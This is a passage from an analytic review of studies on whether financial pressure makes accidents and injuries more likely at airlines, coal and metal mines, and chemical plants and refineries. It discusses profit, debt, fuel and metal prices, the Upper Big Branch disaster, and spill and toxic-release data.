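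One of Rose's results does not fit the idea that airlines skimp on safety because they run out of cash. Working capital (cash and other short-term assets minus short-term debts) measures available money more directly than profit does. Yet small and large airlines with more working capital reported more incidents, and only medium-sized airlines showed the expected pattern of fewer incidents. Rose found this hard to interpret. It may be a quirk of the period, since the incident data cover only six years, but it leaves the reason for the link between profit and safety uncertain.

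### Debt, credit ratings and safety spending

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) studied Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 using different measures of financial health, including debt relative to equity, working capital and operating margin. It included debt because limited liability weakens a heavily indebted firm's incentive to take care, which is what moral hazard means here. According to a review of the field in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024), the Canadian study found more accidents where profits were low, especially at small airlines, and fewer where maintenance spending was high. This agrees with the pattern Rose found in a different country.

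Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal's *Financial health and airline safety* (2004) found that American airlines with better bond ratings had fewer mishaps between 1983 and 1998. A rating reflects an airline's prospects over several years, so it is less sensitive than annual profit to one bad winter or a strike. But ratings change slowly and exist only for airlines that issue rated bonds. Rating agencies also consider the quality of management, so good managers could explain both the rating and the safety record. This evidence does less than Rose's to exclude that possibility.

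Financial trouble could lead to accidents by reducing what airlines spend on safety. In *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) modelled the effect of financial health on accidents as passing through investment in safety, using data from 1991 to 2008. They measured financial health by Altman's Z-score, which combines several accounting ratios to predict bankruptcy. According to a summary by Pérez-Granja and colleagues, airlines that invested more in safety had fewer accidents, and financial health had no direct link to accidents. These results are what one would expect if finances affect safety only through spending.

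Wang, Hofer and Dresner also found that accidents led airlines to invest more. Simple comparisons of spending and safety can therefore mislead, because an airline that spends heavily after a crash will have both high spending and an accident on its record. This may help explain why Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no clear relation between maintenance cost per flight and accidents.

### Airlines close to their profit goal

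All these studies tested whether accidents steadily fall or rise as profits grow. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, argued in *Perils and Profits* (2013) that the relationship between profits and accidents changes direction. His theory comes from research on how organisations respond to goals. People take more risks when a goal is just within reach, and have less reason to when they have comfortably passed it or have no hope of meeting it. This is target pressure, and it can affect even an airline that is not short of cash.

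Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked aircraft. He could not see each airline's profit target, so he inferred it from the airline's recent performance. Accident risk was highest at airlines performing close to their target and fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that performance was above or below it, according to BYU. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

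Madsen doubted that managers deliberately trade safety for profit. He said in The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) that airlines at risk of just missing a target tend "to take a few more risks, or to not act as carefully". He also stressed that the danger was small, citing an estimate that a passenger could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash, or a little over 32,000 years if the risk were 7 percent higher.

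A peak in the middle could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Suppose an airline's goal is a margin of 5 percent, and its risk is 100 at the goal and 93 when the margin is ten points higher or lower. A study of airlines with margins between −5 and 5 percent would show risk rising with profit, while a study of airlines between 5 and 15 percent would show it falling. A straight line fitted to all of them would be flat, and the researcher would report no link.

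Madsen's pattern, in which accident risk peaks near an airline's profit goal, explains Golbe's result better than Rose's. If an airline's goal follows its recent performance, the airline should fall short of it about as often as it exceeds it. A study that compares each airline with itself over many years would then cover both sides of the peak fairly evenly and find little or no overall link between profits and accidents. But Rose found that accidents fell as profits rose, most clearly when comparing each airline with itself. Madsen's pattern fits that result only if risk falls more steeply above the goal than below it, or if airlines behaved differently before 1990.

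An airline can also be far below its goal without being in financial trouble. If its margin drops from 15 to 5 percent, it has missed its goal badly but is still making money. In this kind of model, an airline that has a loss equal to 10 percent of its revenue every year comes to treat that loss as normal, so it meets its goal by repeating it. Madsen's finding therefore does not imply that airlines near bankruptcy are safe.

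The weakest point in Madsen's analysis is the choice of profit goal. An airline's target might be last year's profit, the average of several years, its rivals' profit or a figure agreed with its bank, and each choice puts the peak in a different place. Bromiley and Harris, in *A Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations*, tested three ways of modelling firms' goals with six measures of performance. Their results moderately supported treating a firm's past performance and its peers' performance as two separate goals. A sceptic would want to know whether Madsen's peak still appears under these alternatives. Caskey and Ozel's work on injuries in listed companies has an advantage here because analysts publish the earnings forecasts that those companies try to meet.

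Something other than goals might also produce the peak. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* warns that researchers in this tradition have seldom tested their theory against rival explanations such as rational choice, and so may have confirmed goal-driven behaviour where there was none. In Madsen's study, an airline whose performance is far from its recent level has by definition just changed a great deal. It may have retired its oldest aircraft or abandoned its most difficult routes, and either could lower its accident rate whatever its managers' goals were.

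Some independent evidence supports the claim that airlines become more careful when they do badly. In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) found that airlines performing below their profit goals were more likely to replace aircraft to improve safety, according to INSEAD Knowledge's account, *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety*. They explain that managers who fear for the firm's survival avoid risks that could destroy it. But top executives decide which aircraft to buy, and they know what a crash would do to the company. A supervisor deciding whether to delay a flight for a repair may not be as cautious. According to the same account, however, airlines' safety records decline when margins are low.

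### Other countries and later years

Nearly all the research so far concerns the United States, where regulation is strict. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) covers 110 airlines in 26 countries between 1990 and 2009. More profitable airlines had fewer accidents, as did airlines that spent more on maintaining and overhauling their aircraft. Airlines with less debt or more available cash also tended to have fewer accidents, but these results were not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Airlines were also safer in countries with better law enforcement, stricter regulation and stronger economies.

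Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, reported the same link with profit for 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, along with fewer accidents at better-governed airlines. The two studies share an author, Thomas Walker, and cover mostly the same years, so the second is only partly independent evidence. Hidden differences between airlines are also a bigger problem in international samples. An airline in a rich, well-run country is likely to have better airports and air traffic control, and higher profits, than one in a poor country. Fardnia and colleagues measured several national conditions but pooled their airlines instead of comparing each with itself over time.

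The most detailed recent American study complicates the picture. Pérez-Granja and colleagues used quarterly data on 94 airlines from 1991 to 2018. In a Poisson model with fixed effects, much like Rose's, they found that airlines had more accidents after more profitable quarters, the opposite of her result. They considered this misleading because about nine airline-quarters in ten contained no accident at all, far more than a Poisson model can easily accommodate. They therefore switched to a zero-inflated model, in which the expected number of accidents is

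E = (1 − F)·λ

Higher profit raised both F, the probability that an airline is in a state where it has no accidents, and λ, the expected number of accidents if it is not in that state. Pérez-Granja and colleagues interpret this to mean that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident but, once they have had one, are likely to have more.

The two effects can be combined. With their estimates, a small rise in the profit margin changes the logarithm of E at a rate of

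2.71 − 10.76·F

Higher profit goes with fewer accidents only at airlines whose probability of being in the accident-free state, F, is above about 0.25. At the rest, it goes with more accidents. In the same model, F falls as an airline makes more flights, so profit appears to protect small airlines but not large ones. This is close to what Rose found in data that ended before this sample began, but the agreement is suggestive at most because the model explains the accident data only slightly better than simpler ones.

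Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no relation between profit and incidents, whereas Rose found a strong one. They found fewer deaths at more profitable airlines, but that result comes from only 11 airlines, and a few crashes must largely determine it. When they grouped airlines by profit margin, the two middle groups had the most expected accidents, at about 0.2 per quarter, compared with 0.08 in the most profitable group and 0.05 in the least profitable. This pattern resembles the peak Madsen found. However, these are accidents per airline, not per flight, so the middle groups may have more accidents because their airlines fly more.

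None of these samples includes the pandemic, which caused far larger losses than any they cover. It would be hard to interpret, since airlines lost most of their revenue because they had stopped flying, governments rescued many of them, and pilots came back to work out of practice.

### Fuel prices and the wider economy

Fuel prices have the same advantage in a study of airlines as metal prices in a study of mines, because no single firm can do much to change them. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's operating costs, and airlines cannot easily pass a sudden increase on to passengers. In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) compared fuel prices and other economic conditions with the monthly total of accidents and serious incidents on US airlines from June 1990 to December 2014. There were 1,628 of these events, excluding the attacks of 11 September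 2001.

When fuel prices rose by 10 percent in a month, accidents and incidents were about 8 percent more frequent three months later, or about 0.4 more in a typical month, which had five. Accidents were also more frequent three months after interest rates were high and after the stock market was volatile, which makes it harder for firms to raise money. Industrial production made no clear difference. Accidents were somewhat less frequent when a few airlines carried more of the traffic, as one would expect if price competition harms safety, but that result was just short of statistical significance.

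The three-month delay in the fuel result is a reason for caution. Stamolampros argues that airlines need several months to adjust their operations and that many have hedged by fixing part of their fuel price in advance. That is plausible, but a gradual effect should begin to appear after two months, and he found almost nothing then. One month after a price rise, accidents were if anything less frequent. The result at three months is too strong to dismiss as chance, even allowing for the four delays he tested, but an effect at only one of them is odd.

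The interest rate result is also fragile. Short-term rates fell from nearly 8 percent to almost zero over the period while flying became safer, so the two trends could be unrelated. When Stamolampros assumed that accidents rise in exact proportion to departures, the interest rate effect was no longer significant. The stock market result held up in every version.

Stamolampros then tested two explanations for why economic conditions might affect safety: managers might cut corners to save money, or employees might make more mistakes because they are worried about their jobs. He used workplace safety violations per government inspection at airlines to represent management decisions, and 2,718 Glassdoor reviews by airline employees to represent the state of the staff. Violations rose after increases in fuel prices and interest rates, and staff satisfaction fell when markets were volatile. He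 then estimated how strongly the part of each measure predicted by economic conditions was related to accidents. Violations had a significant effect and employee satisfaction did not, so he concluded that management decisions were the more likely explanation.

He had 286 months of data on violations but only 80 on employee satisfaction, so the comparison is uneven. Lower satisfaction was associated with more accidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so stress among staff remains a possible cause. The method also assumes that fuel prices and interest rates affect accidents only through the decisions that violations measure. Fuel prices could easily matter in other ways, for example if airlines load less reserve fuel and leave pilots fewer options in bad weather. Finally, the inspectors who recorded the violations were checking the safety of airline employees at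 work, not engine maintenance, although an airline that neglects one may also neglect the other.

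## Are mines more dangerous when money is short or when prices are high?

Expensive fuel leaves an airline with less cash but gives it no reason to fly more. In mining, the most volatile price is that of the firm's own product, so researchers can look for the effects of both cash shortages and pressure to produce more in one industry. This is easier in the United States than elsewhere because every mine has had to report its injuries, workers and hours to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator, each quarter since 1983.

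### Unprofitable and indebted coal mines

The evidence on cash pressure comes mostly from coal mining. *Profitability and occupational injuries in U.S. underground coal mines* (Asfaw, Mark and Pana-Cryan, 2012) follows 1,407 mines between 1992 and 2008. It has data on each mine's coal revenue but not its costs, so it measures profitability by inflation-adjusted revenue per hour worked. This is a rough substitute for profit, although labour makes up a third to a half of the cost of mining coal underground.

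Mines with 10 percent more revenue per hour had 0.9 percent fewer injuries per hour worked, 1.1 percent fewer injuries that led to lost workdays, and 1.6 percent fewer of the most serious injuries, meaning deaths and injuries that could easily have killed. Revenue varied widely, from $15 an hour in the poorest tenth of mines to $89 in the richest. The estimates imply 14.3 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers in the poorest group and 11.4 in the richest. For the most serious injuries, the figures are 0.94 and 0.60. Since serious injuries are the hardest to hide, differences in reporting probably do not explain the gap.

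Differences in geology might explain the link between a mine's finances and its safety. A thick, level seam yields more coal per hour and may also be safer to work, in which case extra cash would not make a mine with a thin seam equally safe. Asfaw and colleagues controlled for a mine's age, region, union status and mining method, but not for its seam or the quality of its managers, and they acknowledge that they could not establish causation. A version of their model with fixed effects gave roughly similar results, which makes lasting differences between mines a less likely explanation.

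They also did not control for calendar year. Injury rates fell by 3.2 percent a year over the period while revenue per hour grew by about 2.6 percent a year, so part of the association may just reflect these two trends.

Another result suggests that money mattered, not just efficiency. Revenue per hour is the price of coal multiplied by the tons a miner produces in an hour. When Asfaw and colleagues used tons per hour alone, the link with the most serious injuries was no longer statistically significant. A mine that produces little coal per hour can still be well off if its coal sells for a high price, and prices vary widely between coalfields. In 2009, underground coal sold for about $32 a ton in Utah and $79 in Virginia.

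Chinese research looks at debt and deaths rather than revenue and injuries. *Financial Leverage and Employee Death* (Nie and Zhao, 2015) matched official accident bulletins to the accounts of coal companies from 2001 to 2006. Each additional ten percentage points of debt as a share of assets was associated with about 4.3 percent more deaths. A company at the upper quartile of debt (74 percent of assets) would therefore have about a fifth more deaths than one at the lower quartile (28 percent). The preliminary version, *Leverage and Employee Death* (Nie and Zhao, 2013), put the effect of ten points at 3 percent.

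Nie and Zhao argue that deaths cost companies too little to have pushed them into debt. Before 2005 a company paid at most 80,000 yuan (about $10,000) in compensation for a dead miner and 150,000 yuan in fines. At the usual rate of three deaths per million tons of coal, this came to less than 1 percent of gross profit. The argument is convincing, but it raises a problem for their own explanation, that indebted companies spent less on safety. If deaths cost so little, it is unclear why a company with more cash would have spent it on preventing them.

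Several other results also weaken the case that debt was to blame:

- The link was only marginally significant when Nie and Zhao counted deaths per employee.
- It disappeared among the most indebted quarter of companies, where cash pressure should have been worst.
- The sample contains about 470 deaths a year, while official figures for the whole country averaged about 4,600 a year between 2000 and 2011. Most of the missing deaths were probably at small village mines, but if the bulletins also covered large state-owned companies more fully than others, those companies would appear more deadly than they were. They also tended to carry more debt. Controls for size and ownership reduce this problem without removing it.

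Weak regulation probably explains part of the Chinese death toll, regardless of the companies' finances. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie found that death rates rose when the government handed oversight of mines to local officials. The increase was larger where the regulator came from the area and could collude with mine owners more easily.

### When metal prices rise

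None of these coal studies separates the effect of having more cash from that of having a more valuable product. Charles and colleagues came closer by using the world prices of 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. American mines produced less than a tenth of the world's output of every metal except molybdenum, so no mine could move the price it received. About seven in ten of the mines produced gold, so the results depend heavily on that metal. Gold suits the study, though, because its price follows interest rates and currencies more than the state of American industry.

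The table shows what happened in the quarter after a 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's metal.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Number of injuries | +0.14% |
| Injuries per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Severe injuries (death, permanent disability or days off work) | +0.05% |
| Safety violations | +0.13% |
| Violations involving high negligence by the operator | +0.05% |

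If the price of gold rises by 20 percent, hours rise by about 6 percent and injuries per full-time worker by about 3 percent, which together imply about 9 percent more injuries in total. But when Charles and colleagues estimated the total directly, they found an increase of only about 2.5 percent. That is less than the increase in hours, which would mean that each hour of work had become slightly safer.

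The conflict probably comes from mines with no injuries. Many mines have none in a given quarter, and their injury rate is then zero however many hours the miners work. The estimate for injuries per worker therefore depends heavily on mines that go from no injuries to one. Charles and colleagues added a constant before taking logarithms, which makes the size of that jump partly arbitrary. The constant also shrinks estimates for rare events, so the figures for severe injuries and negligent violations may be too low.

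In their check with a Poisson model, which used the number of injuries instead of the rate, injuries rose 0.12 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.26. There is therefore good evidence that more miners get hurt when prices are high, but the evidence that an hour's work becomes more dangerous is weaker than the headline figure of 0.15 percent suggests.

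The violations help fill this gap because they do not depend on what workers report. Inspectors found more of them when prices were high, including more that the operator should have known about and had no excuse for. This is not conclusive either, because inspectors may have more to look at in a busier mine. But mines with more violations do seem to be more dangerous. Friedman, Shannon and colleagues studied American underground coal mines from 2000 to 2019 in *Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (2023), and found injury rates 2 percent higher for every ten serious violations in a year.

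New workers account for part of the increase in injuries. For each 1 percent rise in price, injuries rose by about 0.15 percent among miners with less than six months at the mine and by about 0.05 percent among those who had been there longer. Hiring new workers is one way a boom makes a mine more dangerous, since the mine could have trained them for longer or expanded more slowly. The increase covered falls, over-exertion, contact with machinery and blows from moving objects.

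A 1 percent price rise increased injuries by 0.19 percent in underground mines and 0.11 percent in surface mines, though the difference could just barely be due to chance. We would expect a larger effect underground if the danger comes from pushing into worse ground, because engineers fix the limits of an open pit before digging starts, while miners underground can keep tunnelling.

Two checks make it more likely that prices caused the extra injuries. First, future prices were unrelated to present injuries, whereas a hidden trend behind both might have linked them. Second, miners had little reason to hurry when prices rose. Wage surveys show that mines paid mostly by the hour and seldom by the amount dug, and Charles and colleagues found no sign that bonuses followed metal prices. The pressure to produce more therefore probably came from managers.

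### Cash without a higher price

To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues studied companies that mined more than one metal. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine and the price of silver rises, it can spend some of the extra money on the gold mine. But gold is worth no more than before, so the company has no new reason to speed up production there.

The test covered 336 mines belonging to 79 companies. When the average price of the metals produced by a company's other mines rose by 10 percent, injuries at the mine fell by 0.2 percent. When the price of the mine's own metal rose by 10 percent, injuries rose by 1.2 percent. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce made no difference.

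The sister-mine result is precise, but cash is not the only possible explanation. The company might move workers to the silver mine, leaving fewer at the gold mine to get hurt. Because the test counts total injuries rather than injuries per hour worked, the gold mine would then look safer even if the work there was just as dangerous. To limit this problem, Charles and colleagues repeated the test with sister mines in other counties, where moving workers is harder, and got almost the same result. The company might also send safety managers from the silver mine, where their time has become expensive, to the gold mine, which would make the gold mine safer without any new spending.

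The timing is also a little odd, because sister-mine prices from two to four quarters earlier had no effect. If the money had bought durable equipment, miners would probably have stayed safer after the price fell back. Charles and colleagues point out that some improvements are quick, such as replacing steel hoisting cables with synthetic ones that recoil less, but this explains why the benefit comes early, not why it goes away. Spending on upkeep and staff would fit the timing better.

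Comparing companies that own one mine with those that own several gives some further support. A mine in a larger group can draw on the group's money at any time, so the cash from a higher price should do less to offset the extra danger. Injuries did rise more at these mines, by 0.16 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, compared with 0.07 percent at single-mine companies. However, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it may also reflect larger groups' ability to expand quickly.

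These results largely reconcile the research on firms with the research on whole economies. Studies of firms mostly pick up differences in cash. A boom brings in cash but also makes output worth more, and in metal mines the higher value of output had the larger effect. A mine can therefore be safer than a poorer mine in every year and still injure more of its workers when prices are high than when they are low.

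The American coal results fit this account less well. Revenue per hour rises with the price of coal, so if coal mines respond to prices as metal mines do, higher revenue per hour should have gone with more injuries, but Asfaw and colleagues found fewer. Their result probably reflects mainly the large and lasting differences between rich and poor mines. Coal mines, many of them small, may also have been shorter of cash than metal mines and so benefited more from high prices.

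### How much output does safety cost?

All of this assumes that a mine has to give up some output to prevent accidents. Many people in the industry believe the opposite, that "a productive mine is a safe mine". Comparing mines cannot settle the question, because good management may make a mine both productive and safe. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) instead studied how coal mines changed after a disaster at another mine in the same state. They reasoned that a disaster makes the next accident more expensive for nearby operators, because the public is angry and the authorities are more likely to see negligence.

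They defined a disaster as an accident that killed at least five people, which gave them five cases between 2000 and 2014. They left out the mines where the disasters happened. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state produced 11 percent less coal per hour worked. Accidents that neither killed nor permanently disabled anyone fell by 18 percent, and deaths fell by 80 percent. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by more than 40 percent, which suggests that mines hired people to supervise the work and did not just tell miners to slow down. Government inspections did not increase.

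The 80 percent figure is almost certainly too high. Deaths were already unusually low in several of the quarters before the disasters, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues acknowledge. Five disasters is also a very small sample, and two of them were in West Virginia. If the difficulty of working the seams was increasing faster there than elsewhere, productivity would have fallen even without the disasters, although it showed no clear decline before them.

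Improving safety did not always reduce output. When a death occurred at the mine itself, inspections there rose by 31 percent in the following year. By the second year, less severe accidents had fallen by 14 percent, with no clear change in productivity. Friedman and colleagues also found that injury rates fell by 10.4 percent in the year after a death. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because rates had been unusually high in the year of the death and tend to return to more ordinary levels after an exceptionally bad year.

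Gowrisankaran and colleagues then asked whether the extra safety after a disaster was worth its cost. They valued deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which economists usually work out from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 1,000 workers each accept $6,500 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, they receive $6.5 million between them for one expected death. The calculation for each hour worked runs as follows:

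- Fewer deaths: 0.26 per million hours × $6.5 million = $1.69
- Fewer less severe accidents: 7.93 per million hours × $30,000 = $0.24
- Total value of the added safety: $1.93
- Lost output: 12.1 percent more hours needed to produce the same coal × $40 an hour = $4.84

The lost output was therefore worth 2.51 times as much as the safety gained ($4.84 ÷ $1.93). This ratio depends heavily on the value placed on a statistical life and the estimated fall in deaths. Gowrisankaran and colleagues relied on research that puts the value of a statistical life between $4 million and $9 million. At $9 million, the ratio falls to 1.9, and at about $18 million the lost output and the safety gained would be worth the same. If the true fall in deaths was half the estimate, the ratio rises to about 4.5.

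The calculation also assigns no value to preventing permanent disabilities, because the estimated change was not significant, or to preventing lung disease from coal dust. More seriously, it leaves out almost all the benefit of preventing another disaster. The five disasters killed 68 people, nearly a quarter of all deaths in underground coal mines in these years, but none of their mines is in the sample. If a precaution made a large explosion less likely, the calculation would count the lost output but little of the benefit.

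Even so, the figures help explain why high prices are dangerous. If a mine cannot hire more people to make up the output lost to safety precautions, the loss grows with the price of coal. The missing third of a ton per hour is worth about $17 when coal sells for $50 a ton and about $33 when it sells for $100.

### Upper Big Branch

The deadliest of the five disasters was an explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine. Federal investigators concluded that a small methane fire had grown into a coal dust explosion. They found that the company had neglected the ventilation that carries methane away and had spread too little rock dust, the crushed limestone that stops coal dust from burning. They blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety. Ventilation and rock dusting both take people away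 from digging coal, so a mine under production pressure would be expected to neglect this kind of work.

Massey disputed this account. It argued that natural gas had suddenly burst through the mine floor in quantities no ordinary precaution could have handled, and complained that the regulator had forced it to change its ventilation against its engineers' advice.

Prosecutors indicted Massey's former chief executive, Donald Blankenship, in 2014. The following year a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of more serious charges concerning false statements to investors and regulators. The verdict supports the claim that Blankenship was willing to break safety rules. It does not settle the dispute between Massey and the investigators over why the miners died, because the jury did not have to decide what caused the explosion.

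## Did financial pressure cause accidents at chemical plants and refineries?

The mining studies mostly count everyday injuries. At a chemical plant or refinery, the greater danger is a fire, explosion or toxic release, which can also harm people who live nearby. Researchers in the United States can study these accidents directly because sites must report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under a rule called the Risk Management Program. The rule followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. Any site that holds more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances must send the EPA a plan for preventing accidents, along with a history of its accidents over the previous five years.

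A site must report an accidental release that caused a death, an injury or significant property damage on site. It must also report any release that it knows caused deaths, injuries, evacuations, sheltering indoors, property damage or environmental damage off site. An injury counts only if it needed more than first aid.

Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues at the Wharton School analysed these records with help from the EPA in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (2007). In the first filings, in 1999 and 2000, 15,145 sites reported 1,896 accidents, which injured 1,923 workers and killed 32. About one site in thirteen had at least one accident.

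Most of these accidents were far smaller than the disasters that led to the rule. The European Union, which collects reports only of major accidents, recorded 20 to 29 a year from roughly 10,000 sites between 2000 and 2005. The American data include about 380 accidents a year. Many of the American sites are not chemical plants. More than a quarter are farm suppliers, and over a fifth treat drinking water or sewage.

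The records also have gaps and mistakes. Sites first reported 42 deaths among emergency workers and the public, but all were data errors. The EPA had expected more than 66,000 sites to file. Congress roughly halved that number by exempting fuels, and many sites cut their stocks below the threshold, but some may have ignored the rule. If those sites were also careless about safety, the data would make the industry look safer than it was.

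### Debt, sales and accidents

Kleindorfer and colleagues tested whether finances mattered at 2,023 sites belonging to 306 parent companies with published accounts. Like Rose in her airline study, they compared each year's accidents and injuries with the parent's finances the year before.

They also had to allow for the fact that some sites are far more dangerous than others. For this they used the number of employees and a measure of hazard:

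H = Σ log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ reporting threshold)

The sum covers all the regulated substances at a site. A site that holds one substance at four times its threshold scores 2, and doubling that amount adds 1. Sites that scored below 5 had less than a 4 percent chance of an accident over five years, while those that scored between 50 and 150 had about a 40 percent chance. The table shows how finances were related to accidents and injuries after this adjustment, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

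| Change in parent company | Accidents per site | Injuries per site |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to equity doubles | +6.3% (−0.7 to 12.8) | +12.2% (3.5 to 21.7) |
| Sales $1 billion higher | −1.9% (−3.4 to −0.4) | −2.6% (−4.5 to −0.7) |
| Return on equity one point higher | −0.8% (−1.4 to −0.1) | −1.3% (−4.2 to 1.6) |

Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute the debt result to limited liability, because an indebted company's creditors would bear much of the cost of a disaster. They suggest that companies with large sales take more care because an accident would disrupt a larger cash flow.

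The evidence for either explanation is modest. Return on assets, which measures profit without the influence of debt, had no clear relation to accidents or injuries. That result is only weak evidence against cash pressure, because the estimate is imprecise. A company with a return five percentage points higher might have anything from 16 percent fewer injuries to 27 percent more. Sales mostly measure a company's size, and a large company may be safer simply because it employs more safety engineers. The injury figures also depend on a few bad events. One company had 43 injuries in a single year, about 7 percent of all injuries in the sample.

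A more serious problem is that the analysis compares different companies and adjusts only for size and hazard, not for location or the age of the equipment. In a separate analysis that adjusted for size and hazard, sites in counties where more than 20 percent of residents were African American still had 1.85 times the accident risk of sites in counties where fewer than 1 percent were. If indebted companies tend to own old plants, debt would be correlated with injuries even if it had no effect on how the plants were run.

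### Do few everyday injuries mean few major accidents?

Many safety managers believe that sites that prevent everyday injuries also prevent explosions, because good management should prevent both. If they are right, injury rates are better evidence about the risk of disasters.

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea by matching 1,086 sites in the EPA's records to the injury figures those sites gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, between 1996 and 2000. The sites averaged 3.4 work-related injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

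Sites with the most serious chemical accidents had fewer everyday injuries. The 53 sites where an accident caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage had 2.6 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.5 at the rest. Differences between industries could explain this. Poultry plants, for example, injure many workers but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants injure fewer workers but hold many dangerous chemicals. The comparison therefore doesn't show that preventing everyday injuries causes chemical accidents.

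Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link in either direction after adjusting for hazard. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but the difference could have been due to chance. The result was similar when they looked only at food processors or only at chemical manufacturers.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate link between injury records and serious accidents. Only 53 sites had serious accidents. If all the sites were split into halves with better and worse injury records, a test would reliably detect a difference only if the worse half had more than twice as many of those 53 sites as the better half. However, a worker hurt in a chemical release can appear in both the injury and accident records, which should have made a link easier to find.

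Later filings also suggest that the two kinds of safety can change separately. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 sites that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Accidents that injured employees or contractors became less common, but accidents with consequences outside the site did not.

Injury rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A study that finds more injuries at indebted firms does not establish that they also have more explosions, and cash problems may still raise the risk of an explosion at a firm whose injury rate has stayed low.

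### Spills at firms short of cash

Accidental spills reflect process safety more closely than falls and cuts do. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, matched spill reports made to the Coast Guard's National Response Center with the financial accounts of listed American companies from 1990 to 2012. Both the companies responsible and members of the public can report a spill, so the count does not depend entirely on companies' honesty.

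Their model treats spill prevention as one investment competing with others for money. If M is spending on prevention, P(M) the probability of a spill, S the cost of a spill to the firm and C(E) the extra cost of raising an amount E from outside, the firm spends on prevention until

−P′(M)·S = 1 + C′(E)

In the model, a firm spends on prevention until the last dollar saves as much in expected spill costs as it costs to raise. A firm with more cash of its own needs less outside money, so that last dollar costs less to raise and the firm spends more on prevention. If the firm finds a profitable new project, it has to raise more money, which makes the last dollar more expensive, and it spends less on prevention. The model therefore predicts more spills both at firms short of cash and at firms with good opportunities to grow.

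The data fit both predictions. Cohn and Deryugina compared each firm with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow was associated with about 2 percent fewer spills that year and 3.5 percent fewer the next. Firms also had more spills when their sales were growing quickly. Spills caused by operator error were correlated with cash flow in the same year, while those caused by equipment failure were correlated with cash flow in the year before. This would make sense if overworked staff make mistakes right away but neglected equipment takes time to fail.

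The effect of cash flow on spills looks small. One standard deviation of cash flow in this sample equals 62 percent of a firm's assets, because the sample includes many firms with very large losses. For an ordinary manufacturer, a rise in cash flow equal to 10 percent of assets would be large, but it would imply only about 0.6 percent fewer spills the next year.

Cohn and Deryugina found larger effects when they studied two of the shocks that Cohn and Wardlaw had used:

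- Companies with foreign profits to bring home in the 2004 tax holiday had fewer spills afterwards than similar companies without them.
- Companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due within a year when credit dried up in late 2007 had more spills afterwards than similar companies that did not.

Both differences appeared in the second and third years after the event, about when we would expect them if spending on prevention takes time to work. The estimates are less precise than those for cash flow, but together they make bad management a less likely explanation, because managers could hardly have planned their company's repayment dates around a crisis they did not foresee.

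Cohn and Deryugina found weaker evidence for an effect of debt itself. Firms had slightly more spills when their debts were higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is one reason to doubt that debt caused the injuries in the Wharton data, since Cohn and Deryugina controlled for lasting differences between companies and Kleindorfer and colleagues did not.

### Toxic releases

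Most toxic pollution is routine and legal. Factories produce toxic by-products every day and choose whether to recycle, treat or release them. Releasing them is usually cheapest, so studies of these releases measure whether firms save money at other people's expense, rather than whether they have accidents.

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied the toxic releases that listed American companies reported to the EPA from 1990 to 2014. They used the language of companies' annual filings to identify firms short of finance, and found that these firms released more toxic chemicals. They then looked at three sources of easier money: the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of property that firms could offer as collateral, and rises in share prices caused by money flowing into mutual funds. According to their summary, toxic releases fell by 8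 to 18 percent, or about 14 percent on average.

Each source of money has its own weakness as evidence. Property prices, for example, rise in local booms, which could also change what factories produce. That problem would not affect the tax holiday, so the agreement between the three is fairly strong evidence that money matters. Two other studies support this conclusion. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found lower emissions at plants whose parent companies benefited more from a change in American monetary policy that made finance easier to get. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, also found lower emissions after some states passed laws that made borrowing easier for firms.

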